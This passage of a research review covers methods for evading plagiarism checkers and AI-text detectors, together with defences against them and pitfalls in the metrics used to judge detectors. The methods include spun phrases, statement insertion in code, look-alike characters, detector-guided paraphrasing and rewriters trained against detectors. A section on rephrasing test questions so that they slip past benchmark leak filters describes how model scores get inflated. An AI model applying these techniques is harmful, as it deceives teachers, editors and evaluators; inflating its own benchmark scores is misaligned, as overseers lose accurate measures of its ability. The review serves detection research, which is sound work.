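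The Problematic Paper Screener, which Cabanac and colleagues launched in 2021, has exposed most of the papers by searching the scientific literature for a list of known tortured phrases. People then check the hits. By February 2025 the list contained 6,545 phrases. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screener had by then flagged more than 18,000 papers with at least five different phrases each, and that publishers had retracted 2,900 of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers in one batch, including one that discussed "savvy lattices" instead of smart grids.

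But the list is itself a word-matching detector, so a new synonym gets past it. Spinbot gave "enormous data", "huge data" and "large data" for "big data" on successive runs, and the screener can only search for versions someone has already noticed. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, propose looking for improbable wording instead. Their program hides each word of a phrase in turn and uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to estimate how likely the hidden word is. It flags the phrase if the average logarithm of these probabilities falls below −8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 3,000. They use a fixed threshold because, if an entire paper had been spun, its odd phrases would look normal compared with the rest of the text.

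A single similarity score catches reworded text only when the rewording is clumsy. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which large language models paraphrased original work well enough to deceive both human readers and plagiarism software.

The experiment used models with up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3 from 2020, but newer models paraphrase better. A fluent paraphrase removes the runs of matching text without adding odd wording that a reader, a list or a probability check could detect.

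### Rephrased test questions

The same gap affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare language models. A model trained on those questions can answer from memory, so developers run leak filters, which remove training passages that overlap with the test.

For example, someone could rephrase the question "A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each. How much money does she make?" as "At $3 per loaf, what does a baker earn from 12 loaves?" The two versions share no run of three words, but the answer to both is $36. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that rephrased test questions could pass leak filters and inflate the benchmark scores of models trained on them.

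Rephrasing a test question to hide it in a model's training data is even easier than disguising a spun paper, because no editor or reviewer has to find the wording natural. A question can also leak by accident, when a web page discusses it in different words. Testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty, written after its training, would expose the problem, because the model can't have memorised the answers.

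### Copied program code

Plagiarism checkers for programming assignments ignore much of what a student can easily change. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (Cheers, Lin and Smith, 2021) describes the main designs. Some tools compare the text of two programs directly. Others, including the widely used MOSS and JPlag, convert each program into a sequence of tokens, such as keywords and operators. JPlag then covers as much of one sequence as it can with matching runs from the other. Because the conversion discards names, comments and layout, a student gains nothing by renaming every variable.

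The score still depends on the order of the tokens and the length of the matching runs. Suppose a checker ignores runs shorter than ten tokens because short runs also occur in unrelated programs. A student copies a program of 90 tokens and inserts a harmless statement after every ninth token. All 90 copied tokens remain in their original order, but no matching run reaches ten tokens, so the similarity is zero. Changing every third word of a sentence breaks up matching runs in the same way.

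Cheers and colleagues tested 11 tools on simulated student plagiarism and found that none withstood many small structural changes spread through a program. JPlag and another token-based tool, Plaggie, were the most robust. The team saw more promise in tools that compare graphs of how the parts of a program depend on each other, but these need much more computation.

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested two fixes for JPlag. The first, normalisation, works out which statements affect which others. It deletes statements that have no effect and puts the rest in a standard order, which undoes insertion and reordering. The second, match merging, joins neighbouring matches separated by small gaps, whatever caused the gaps. The table gives the median similarity for one of their six assignments, a tic-tac-toe game. The first three rows compare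 each disguised copy with its source.

| Pair of programs | JPlag alone | Normalisation | Merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with inserted statements | 5% | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Copy with automatic restructuring | 14% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 28% | 28% | 39% | 38% |
| Two unrelated student programs | 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% |

With JPlag alone, the copies with inserted statements resembled their sources slightly less than unrelated programs resembled each other. Normalisation completely reversed this, but it did nothing against restructuring, which rewrites statements that the program needs. Merging helped somewhat against all three disguises. In two C++ assignments, normalisation or merging alone raised the median similarity for copies with inserted statements from about 19% to around 40%, and using both raised it to about 74%.

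In those tests, the disguises were finished before the repairs were applied. Sağlam and Schmid also ran an adaptive attack with MOSSad, a program that keeps inserting statements until JPlag's score falls below a target, here 25%. They gave it ten programs from each of the two C++ assignments. Without the repairs, the median time to reach the target was 24 minutes for one assignment and 48 for the other, and the programs roughly doubled in size. With both repairs running, the times rose to 110 and 190 minutes, and the programs grew to more than four times their original length. The target was lenient, since unrelated programs typically score 10–15%.

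The repairs made evasion harder but still possible. Three hours of computing may not deter a student who can leave a laptop running overnight. The length of the result, another feature that the similarity score ignores, is a bigger problem for the student, because a tutor will notice a short exercise that is four times too long.

GPT-4's rewrites don't have this weakness, and Sağlam and Schmid consider them harder for a human reader to spot. Their median similarity ranged from 20% to 67%, depending on the assignment. On one C++ assignment, the two repairs together left the median at 19%, no better than before. However, GPT-4 didn't always preserve what a program did, and for three programs of more than 300 lines, over 50 attempts produced no valid version. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models handle much longer programs, so such failures are probably less common now.

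### Texts that sit close together

Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of wording, so a good paraphrase should stay close to its source. Maiti and colleagues use it to trace tortured phrases back to the original terms. Their program looks for the reference paper with the closest embedding, then the closest sentence in that paper, then the closest run of one to five words in that sentence.

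In a test on 300 phrases, it recovered the right term for 71 (23.67%), while a language model without access to the sources recovered none. The test supplied the correct source paper for every phrase, so the low figure can't be due to failing to find the paper. Perhaps the spinner had damaged the meaning too much. "Counterfeit consciousness" isn't a close paraphrase of "artificial intelligence" for a reader who doesn't already know the original term.

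An embedding also loses information, because it represents a text of any length with a fixed number of values, 384 in the model that Maiti and colleagues used. The simplest embeddings average the vectors of the individual words, so "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" get the same embedding and a cosine similarity of 1, although the defendant is different. Modern models take word order into account and can distinguish these two sentences, but their embeddings still lose some information.

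One way to lower a document's similarity score is to dilute the copied material with other passages. Suppose a document's embedding is the average of its passages' embeddings, which all have the same length, and the added passages' embeddings all point in one direction, at right angles to that of the copied material. With k added passages for each copied one, the cosine similarity between the document and its source is 1/√(1 + k²).

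| Added passages per copied passage | Cosine with the source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.32 |

Dilution leaves the copied passage intact word for word, so even a simple word matcher would find it. Comparing the documents sentence by sentence also defeats dilution, but two papers of 300 sentences each then require 90,000 comparisons, and each one could produce an accidental match.

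An attacker can also aim for a high score by creating an embedding collision, in which two texts with different meanings have similar embeddings. As a toy example, suppose the target text has the embedding (4, 3) and the attacker's message has (0, 5). Their cosine similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. If embeddings add when texts are combined, the attacker can append filler with the embedding (8, 1). The total is (8, 6), which points in the same direction as (4, 3), so the cosine rises to 1 even though the message is still in the text. Such a collision could push an irrelevant document to the top of search results, or let a distorted rewrite pass as faithful when software uses embeddings to check that the meaning was preserved.

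Real embedding models don't combine words so simply, so an attacker would have to search for suitable filler, which is easier with a copy of the model. The main difficulty is that the filler's vector has to point in a particular direction while the text still makes sense in context. A reader or a check for improbable wording may catch filler that doesn't make sense.

### When innocent documents look alike

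Using a score that ignores more surface detail, or lowering the threshold, can catch more disguised copies, but it also makes innocent documents more likely to be flagged. Two students who answer the same essay question will write about the same things, so their essays will have similar embeddings. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared topic vector and an individual vector, and all three vectors are at right angles to one another. If the shared vector is twice as long as each individual vector, the cosine similarity between the essays is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, though neither student copied anything. A threshold low enough to catch a heavily reworded copy could easily flag this pair as well.

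Cheers and colleagues mention a tool that compares the values a program holds in memory while it runs, on the grounds that some of them survive any disguise that preserves the program's behaviour. But every correct solution to a programming assignment has to behave in the same way, so the closer a score comes to measuring only behaviour, the less it can distinguish a copy from an independent correct answer. Evidence of copying often lies in details that the task didn't require, which are also the ones an attacker can change most freely.

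Merging matches also has this side effect, but to a lesser degree. In Sağlam and Schmid's six assignments, it raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. They judge the practical effect negligible or small, and the similarity of disguised copies usually rose much more.

Detectors built around tortured phrases also produce false alarms. Clausse and colleagues searched for abbreviations that don't match the preceding words, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)", because a spinner often rewrites the name but leaves the abbreviation unchanged. Their software produced 9,322 hits in a repository of social science papers. They had checked 5,048 of these by hand, and most were harmless. Many came from translation, as in "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the abbreviation belongs to the French name. The search turned up five problematic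 documents. Papers about tortured phrases can also trigger false alarms. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) expects to be flagged itself and relies on the human check to clear it.

The problem gets worse as the number of comparisons grows. A class of 50 students produces 1,225 pairs of submissions, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would flag about 12 even if nobody had copied. In a class of 300, it would flag about 450. An operator who wants few false accusations therefore has to set a stricter threshold for a larger class, which makes disguised copies harder to catch.

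A high score can also have causes other than copying. When Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 solve three assignments from scratch, its solutions to the same task had median similarities of 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for programs by different students. Two students who each ask GPT-4 for a solution may therefore look as if one copied from the other, and accusing them of copying would be wrong even if both had broken the rules.

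Sağlam and Schmid therefore use the score to decide which pairs a person should read first. They mixed 50 of GPT-4's tic-tac-toe programs with the students' own, which gave 220,780 pairs, and ranked the pairs by similarity with both repairs enabled. Someone reading from the top would have seen 90% of the generated programs within the first 158 pairs.

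## How do attackers alter a machine-written document to escape detection?

To escape detection, an attacker has to change whatever the detector measures, such as how predictable the words are. This differs from hiding plagiarism, which requires breaking the match between a document and its source, because a machine-written essay usually has no source. The smallest edits swap individual characters and leave the page looking the same. Larger ones replace words or rewrite the whole text. An attacker can also change the generator so that its output needs no editing.

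### Look-alike and invisible characters

The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical, but computers store them as different characters. A language model may treat "paper" as one common token. If an attacker replaces the "a" with the Cyrillic letter, the word splits into pieces such as "p", "а" and "per", which almost never occur together in English. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, split words in the same way.

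The detector's score then depends on tokens that have little to do with the words on the page, and it can rise or fall. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate from Shill and Nandi, who applied these edits and two kinds of rewording to machine texts from the RAID collection. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model.

| Detector | Untouched | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
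|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 80% | 30% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 8% | 6% | 22% | 59% |
| Average log-probability | 21% | 11% | 95% | 9% | 6% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 19% |

Invisible characters reduced both classifiers' detection rates to zero, but raised the rate for average log-probability from 21% to 95%, probably because the characters followed a regular pattern. After a few repetitions, a language model can predict the next character in the pattern almost with certainty, which makes the whole text look more predictable. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the operator uses could therefore make detection more likely.

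Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested replacing letters with look-alikes against another RoBERTa classifier. The evasion rate rose with the number of replaced letters but levelled off at 41%. The classifier was poor even without an attack. At its default threshold, it flagged 76% of human-written research abstracts, and a threshold strict enough to clear them caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts.

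### Cleaning the text before scoring it

Because these edits don't change the words on the page, software can reverse them. Shill and Nandi cleaned the attacked documents by deleting zero-width characters, converting look-alike letters back with a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC, a standard procedure that replaces variant forms of a character with a single form. They then scored the documents again with the same thresholds. NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, because Unicode, the international standard for character codes, treats them as different letters. In Creanga and Dinu's test, NFKC alone left the evasion rate at 41%, while a table of look-alikes cut it to 2%.

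The next table shows how closely Shill and Nandi's documents matched their originals before and after cleaning, measured by the overlap in three-character sequences. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Edit | Overlap before cleaning | Overlap after cleaning | Restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |
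| Paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0% |

Cleaning the texts with invisible characters returned all nine detectors to their original detection rates. For look-alike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Cleaning restored few of those documents exactly, mainly because the table of look-alikes lacked one for the capital "I". Extra spaces between words had reduced RoBERTa's detection rate to zero, but collapsing each run of spaces into one restored every detector to at least 90% of its original rate.

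A larger table of look-alikes can work worse than a small one. Unicode's own list has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters and digits, and some of its mappings are wrong, such as a look-alike capital "I" that becomes a lower-case "l". Applying the list altered 15% of unattacked RAID documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and raised the FPR of four of the nine detectors.

But the small table worked so well partly because Shill and Nandi built it around the letters used in RAID's attack. On DetectRL, a second collection of texts, it reversed only 62% of the substitutions, and detection recovered to between 16% and 91% of its original level. The DetectRL attack also replaced words, which accounts for some of the shortfall. An adaptive attacker would choose characters that the table doesn't cover. Even so, foreign letters inside ordinary English words are suspicious in themselves,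 and Creanga and Dinu point out that they are easy to find by inspecting the character codes.

### Synonyms

Attackers can replace words with synonyms. A cleaning program cannot reverse these substitutions, because the new words are ordinary English and the text holds no record of the old ones. Likelihood-based detectors are vulnerable to this attack because machine text consists largely of highly probable words, and most replacements are less probable.

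In the earlier nine-word example for Fast-DetectGPT, a machine passage made up entirely of the model's top choices scored 3, and a human passage with five top choices scored about 0.3. If an attacker replaces two words of the machine passage with less likely ones, its score falls to (7 − 2)/3, or about 1.7. If the attacker also replaces one top choice and one less likely word in the human passage with less likely synonyms, only the first replacement affects the score, which falls to (4 − 5)/3, or about −0.3, half the drop of the machine passage.

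Shill and Nandi's attack replaced about a fifth of the words. It shifted the scores of likelihood-based detectors toward the human side, and the shift was 1.2 to 2.5 times as large for machine text as for human text. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 69% to 22%.

The attack barely affected the trained classifiers. RADAR's AUROC fell by 0.008 and RoBERTa's by 0.028, compared with 0.181 for Binoculars. Shill and Nandi attribute the difference to classifiers relying on style and general word choice instead of the probability of each token. But resisting the attack doesn't necessarily make a classifier the better detector, because Binoculars still caught 30% of machine texts after the attack, more than either classifier caught before it.

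Some attackers search for the words that matter most to a particular detector and replace them. Gu and colleagues tested one such method, TextFooler, which evaded a RoBERTa classifier in 7% to 59% of cases, depending on the type of text, but never evaded Binoculars. Its rewrites in the Binoculars test stayed very close to the originals, so it probably replaced too few words to shift an average taken over the whole text. The search also needed about 2,900 queries to the detector per document, so it would not work against a detector that allows only a few.

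Creanga and Dinu ran a similar search against their classifier, making one swap at a time and keeping the one that lowered the score most. For 49 of 50 texts, they found no swap worth making. They infer that the evidence is spread across the text rather than concentrated in a few giveaway words. The search may instead have failed because the classifier's scores were too high. Machine texts scored above 0.98 on average, and even a useful swap may hardly move a score that close to 1.

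Replacing words with synonyms preserves meaning well by the usual measure, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and altered texts. The average similarity was 0.92 for synonyms and 0.87 for paraphrase. But a synonym can fit its context very badly, as in "counterfeit consciousness", and a check for improbable wording could catch the clumsiest cases.

### Paraphrasing the whole text

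A paraphrase attack also changes sentence structure, so it can remove patterns that synonyms leave intact. DIPPER (Krishna et al., 2023) is a language model built for paraphrasing. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) reports that DIPPER cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate.

DIPPER has much less effect on newer detectors. In Shill and Nandi's tests on RAID, it lowered Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%. On DetectRL, it made machine text easier to detect, raising the rate from 73% to 78% for Binoculars and from 41% to 55% for RADAR. DIPPER paraphrases with a language model that tends to choose probable words, so it replaces the generator's statistical pattern with its own.

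That doesn't apply to every kind of general rewriting. DetectRL also includes texts that a program translated into another language and back. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 73% to 9% on those texts and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 65% to 7%, while RADAR's rose from 41% to 43%. Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa classifier also withstood translation, missing only 2% of the texts. A translation system has to choose words that fit the foreign sentence, which may explain why likelihood-based detectors score its English as less predictable.

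Asking a model to make text sound human has had limited success in evading detection. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, tested rewriting by a small language model. Light rewriting made the text no harder for any detector to distinguish from human writing, and heavy rewriting only partly evaded detection. Creanga and Dinu put machine texts through three rounds of such rewriting, and their classifier still caught 95% of them.

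They attribute this to vocabulary. Rewriting raised the share of distinct verbs among all verbs from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. However, a shorter text has fewer chances to repeat a verb, and the rewrites contained 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the machine originals and 62 in the human texts. Part of the difference may therefore come from the shortening.

### Paraphrasing again and again

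If one paraphrase isn't enough, an attacker can paraphrase the result. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, expected repeated paraphrasing to make text more like human writing. They paraphrased 100 human texts and 100 machine texts ten times each and tracked their embeddings. The human texts moved away from the originals, with the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) growing from 0.085 to 0.134, but came no closer to the machine texts. The model's internal representations changed less between rounds than the embeddings did, which Zha and colleagues take to mean that the content shifts while the style of generation persists.

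Their detection results for RADAR fit that reading. On pairs of sentences, RADAR's AUROC for separating human writing from machine text was 0.910, and 0.909 when the machine text had been paraphrased three times. On single sentences, both figures were about 0.80. These results contradict the paper's statement that detectors "fail catastrophically" on such text. But RADAR's detection rate at 1% FPR was low with or without paraphrasing, at 14% for pairs and 6% for single sentences, which provide very little evidence. Paraphrasing did reduce Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on pairs, from 0.79 to 0.61.

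Zha and colleagues also tested whether detectors could distinguish paraphrased human-written sentences from paraphrased machine-written ones. RADAR's AUROC fell to 0.75 for pairs and 0.63 for single sentences, and most other detectors were near chance. A person who runs their own writing through a paraphraser may therefore get text that a detector can't distinguish from paraphrased machine writing.

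### Letting a detector guide the rewriting

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, used a detector to guide every word choice, which ordinary paraphrasing does not do. At each step, the paraphrasing model proposes several plausible next tokens, which keeps the text on topic. The program appends each one to the text written so far, runs the detector on the result and keeps the token with the most human-like score.

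The tests covered eight detectors, including two that look for watermarks. Paraphrasing guided by a RoBERTa classifier reduced the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 87.88% on average, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 6% counts as 88%. The average detection rate was 47% for untouched text, 28% after plain paraphrasing and 8% after guided paraphrasing. The two watermark detectors caught practically every untouched text, but only 13% and 29% of texts after guided paraphrasing.

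The attack used only one of the eight detectors as a guide, but it transferred widely to the others. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 32% to 0.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all converge on similar criteria for human writing, so text that passes one tends to pass the others.

A simpler explanation for the likelihood-based detectors is that guided paraphrases are less predictable. Whenever the guide overrides the paraphraser's most probable word, the text gains a less probable one. Plain paraphrases had an average perplexity of 9.3, while guided ones had 14 to 17, close to the 15.0 of human texts. This difference would lower a likelihood-based score even if the detectors had nothing else in common. The results for RADAR also count against the idea that the detectors all rely on the same features. When another classifier was the guide, RADAR's AUROC stayed the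 same or rose, although its detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 12% to between 4% and 8%.

The size of the effect depends on the texts. Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, tested several paraphrase attacks, including versions of this one, on text from Qwen3-8B, a more recent model. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 82% to between 39% and 46%, a much smaller drop. A large RoBERTa detector caught more of the paraphrased texts (58% to 62%) than of the untouched ones (54%). The 87.88% figure was measured on one set of mostly older machine texts and isn't a reliable forecast for others.

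### Training a rewriter on detector scores

Guided paraphrasing uses a detector at every word. An attacker can instead train a rewriting model against the detector beforehand, as David and Gervais did with AuthorMist, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model wrote several versions of each machine text, and the detector scored them. Training then made the versions with better-than-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A Kullback–Leibler penalty limited how far the model could move from the way it wrote before training, as in the best-reply formula described earlier.

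They trained six models, each against a different detector, and tested them on 300 rewritten news summaries. Each model got at least 92% of its texts past the detector it had trained against. (The paper's abstract gives a lower range, 78.6% to 96.2%.) Success against other detectors varied. The table shows the share of texts that escaped three commercial detectors before and after rewriting by three of the models.

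| Detector tested | Before rewriting | Trained on Originality.ai | Trained on GPTZero | Trained on OpenAI's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0% | 94% | 44% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 4% | 84% | 92% | 2% |
| Sapling | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |

Training against OpenAI's detector transferred poorly because the detector had missed every unaltered machine text, so its scores gave the model little to improve on. Training against the detector that was hardest to evade produced the most widely effective attack.

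A detector can have a high evasion rate and still partly distinguish machine-written from human-written text. GPTZero missed 92% of the rewrites aimed at it, but its AUROC was 0.79. Lowering its threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have led to more false accusations.

MASH, Gu and colleagues' method, needs a much smaller model, with about 0.1 billion parameters. The team observed that a language model can easily make human writing machine-like, but the reverse is hard. They therefore had a model rewrite human texts to be machine-like and trained the small model to recover the originals. They then trained it to prefer the human originals over its own attempts that the detector had flagged. Finally, a larger model polished individual sentences, and the program kept each change only if the detector still classified the text as human.

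Across six collections and five detectors, 92% of the rewritten texts escaped detection, 24 percentage points more than with the strongest earlier methods. The rewriting worked less well on Reuters news articles, 59% of which got past the commercial detector Scribbr. Rewriters trained against classifiers also evaded Binoculars, but those trained against Binoculars didn't evade the classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the operator uses would therefore do better to train against a classifier.

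Both methods move most of the detector queries to the training stage. Training AuthorMist took 16 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors per detector, but it then needed only a few queries per document. Charmer, an older method that searches for character edits, made almost 19,000 queries per document in Gu and colleagues' tests. A detector's operator can slow the training by limiting queries, but not when the detector's code is public. The operator can also train the detector on the attack's output, which cut MASH's success to nearly zero but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 18.7% on average.

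### Changing how the generator chooses words

An attacker who runs the generator can change how it picks each word instead of rewriting the text afterwards. A common control is the temperature, which determines how strongly the generator favours probable words. Suppose that at temperature 1 it would choose one word with probability 90% and another with 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of that ratio, giving 3 to 1, or probabilities of 75% and 25%. The text then contains more unlikely words, so a likelihood-based detector gives it a more human-like score.

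Zhou and colleagues' method, EASE, makes large changes where one next word is much more likely than the others and small changes where many words are about equally likely. It also raises or lowers the probabilities of individual words. The method does not use a detector and adds less than 1% to the generation time.

On text from Qwen3-8B, the average detection rate of five detectors at a 1% false positive rate fell from 65.5% to 33.9%. Binoculars' rate fell from 97.5% to 69.0% on that text, and from 95.5% to 37.5% and from 36.5% to zero on text from two other models. The adaptive part of the method contributed little, since applying the same strength at every word still lowered the average to 36.1%. Most of the effect came from making the output less predictable.

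EASE raised perplexity from 4.2 to 7.8 for Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of quality as negligible because the texts shared about as many words as before with the human passages they were meant to continue. That comparison doesn't test whether the statements in the text are true. EASE intervenes most where a model is most confident, which is often at a name, a date or the second half of a fixed phrase. It could therefore introduce errors that would hardly change the number of shared words.

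The choice of generator can matter more than any attack on the finished text. For Binoculars, the gap in AUROC between text from ChatGPT and text from the older model MPT is three times as large as the loss from swapping in synonyms, the most effective attack against it. The same was true, to varying degrees, of eight of Shill and Nandi's nine detectors. Every detector did best on a generator that always picked the most probable word and worst on one that sampled at random. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, found that commercial detectors largely miss text from models that haven't had the usual further training as assistants. An attack that exploits this cut detection by one such detector, Pangram, from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the cost per query.

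### What evasion costs in quality

Under the best-reply formula, an attacker who puts more weight on evasion accepts text further from the model's normal writing. Some experiments show this trade-off within a single method. When Zhou and colleagues left out EASE's temperature change, perplexity fell from 7.8 to 5.2, but the average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 48.7%. Gu and colleagues found that training MASH against the detector lowered the quality of its writing, which the polishing step then restored.

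Across methods, evasion is much less closely tied to loss of quality, and undirected rewriting can damage a text without doing much to hide it. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the paraphrases from 1 to 5. Plain paraphrases averaged 4.75, while guided ones averaged about 4.5 but were much harder to detect. Three rounds of plain paraphrasing lowered the rating to 4.26 and still left far more text detectable than guided paraphrasing did.

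These ratings may miss serious errors. David and Gervais report embedding similarities above 0.94 for AuthorMist but noticed that it sometimes changed the meaning, especially in technical passages. Some of its rewrites also reached perplexities of 300 to 400, far above the 50 to 75 typical of the human texts. A detector that flagged unusually high perplexity as well as unusually low perplexity might catch those rewrites.

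*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested whether facts survive rewriting by 11 humanizers, commercial tools that promise to make machine text pass as human. A program compared the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases before and after rewriting in 20 documents that contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents.

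Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings or rhetorical questions, where a change does little harm. Excluding quotations, the tools still altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of documents. Changing "340 patients" to "430 patients" would make a sentence false but barely change its embedding, so a similarity score would probably not reveal the error. Other AI systems, not people, checked the program's accuracy, and one of them disputed 5 of 31 flagged changes.

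It is unclear whether evading detection requires distorting the facts. Wang and colleagues found that tools that kept more details tended to evade detectors less often (a correlation of −0.46), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship. The two tools that evaded worst still altered details in 55% and 45% of the documents, so an attacker can evidently reduce a document's quality and gain little evasion.

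A vendor's tool can also perform very differently across studies. Seven commercial detectors gave the output of one of those two tools an average score of 0.13, where 1 means certainly human. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero missed over 96% of research abstracts rewritten with a humanizer from the same company. The studies used different texts and different sets of detectors, and the tool may have changed.

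A low detection rate after rewriting doesn't prove that the rewriting caused it. Wang and colleagues also ran an open humanizer on machine-written versions of US government texts, and it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. Binoculars caught only 8% of the rewrites at a 5% false positive rate, but it had caught only 5% of the drafts before humanizing. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, caught 73% of the drafts and 57% of the rewrites, so the humanizer did reduce detection by Jev.

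An attacker can compare the rewrite with the draft and correct any facts that changed, though each correction may move the detector's score back toward "machine-written". A teacher or editor who receives only the rewrite cannot make this comparison.

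## How can the scores used to judge detectors and attacks mislead?

An attack can look like a failure or a success in the same experiment, depending on the score. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased machine texts with DIPPER, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, as if the texts had become easier to detect. But its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) fell from 74% to 68%. Both changes were statistically significant. AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors in the study, yet all nine caught fewer texts at the fixed FPR.

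### AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC is the average detection rate across all FPRs from 0% to 100%, and FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. If a detector stopped catching anything at those FPRs, its AUROC would fall by at most 0.01.

Both results for Binoculars can be true because AUROC also depends on how the missed texts scored. A machine text that passes the 1% threshold outscores nearly all human texts. Before the attack, 74% of machine texts passed, which accounts for 0.74 of the AUROC. The other 0.114 came from the 26% that the detector missed, so those texts outscored an average of 0.114/0.26, or about 44%, of human texts. After paraphrasing, the same calculation gives about 80% for the missed texts.

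| | Before paraphrase | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught at 1% FPR | 74% | 68% |
| Machine texts missed | 26% | 32% |
| Human texts that an average missed text outscores | 44% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.854 | 0.935 |

The missed texts moved much closer to the threshold without crossing it, while some texts that had been above it slipped below. An operator with a strict threshold therefore gains nothing from the shift. Binoculars tends to mistake text from older models such as MPT for human writing, and the missed texts probably moved closer because DIPPER made this text more predictable.

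AUROC can also hide large differences between detectors when there is no attack. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 detectors on 100 human and 100 machine texts. GLTR had an AUROC of 0.940 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.956, but at 1% FPR GLTR caught 20% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT 85%. The same problem can occur even when AUROCs are close to 1. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of one trained classifier. Two of them had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.994, and both caught 98.8% of machine texts at 5% FPR. At 1% FPR, the version with the higher AUROC caught 87% and the other 94%.

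Detection rates at a low FPR can also mislead, because they depend on the few highest-scoring human texts. With 100 human texts, an FPR of 1% allows one false positive and an FPR of 0.1% allows none. Another detector in Li and colleagues' comparison, TOCSIN, caught 79% of machine texts at 1% FPR and 0% at 0.1%, apparently because one human text outscored every machine text. AUROC is calculated from every pair of human and machine texts, so a single odd document barely affects it.

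Researchers have proposed compromises that focus AUROC on low FPRs. *DACTYL* (2025), which found that 20 detection papers varied widely in their main metrics, describes a partial AUROC that ignores FPRs above a chosen limit. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC whose weight halves with every five percentage points of FPR. This puts half the total weight on FPRs below 5% but only 13% on those below 1%, so a school that wants a 1% FPR still needs to know the detection rate at that FPR.

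Averaging AUROC over several detectors can mislead as well. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model against two detectors and tested it on four. The average AUROC after the attack was 0.43, which looks like chance, but the individual values were 0.055 for Binoculars, 0.089 for Fast-DetectGPT, and 0.691 and 0.891 for two trained classifiers. The paper describes the two lowest as close to chance, although 0.055 means that the machine text outscored the human text in only one pair in 18. Reversing Binoculars' scores would separate these rewrites from human writing with an AUROC of 0.945, though it would fail on ordinary machine text.

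### Altering the human texts too

Most robustness tests alter the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi call this one-sided. In their two-sided protocol, they apply the same edit to both groups:

one-sided AUROC = altered machine texts against untouched human texts

two-sided AUROC = altered machine texts against altered human texts

The researchers also kept the threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts and counted how many altered human texts it flagged. They ran nine detectors on two collections, RAID and DetectRL, with 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each. They used eleven attacks from RAID. For DetectRL, they used its six attacks plus RAID's invisible characters, for a total of 162 combinations of detector and attack across both collections.

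The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations, 31 of them significantly. The two-sided measure rose significantly in none of the 162 and fell significantly in 93.

| Detector | Edit | Untouched AUROC | One-sided | Two-sided | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
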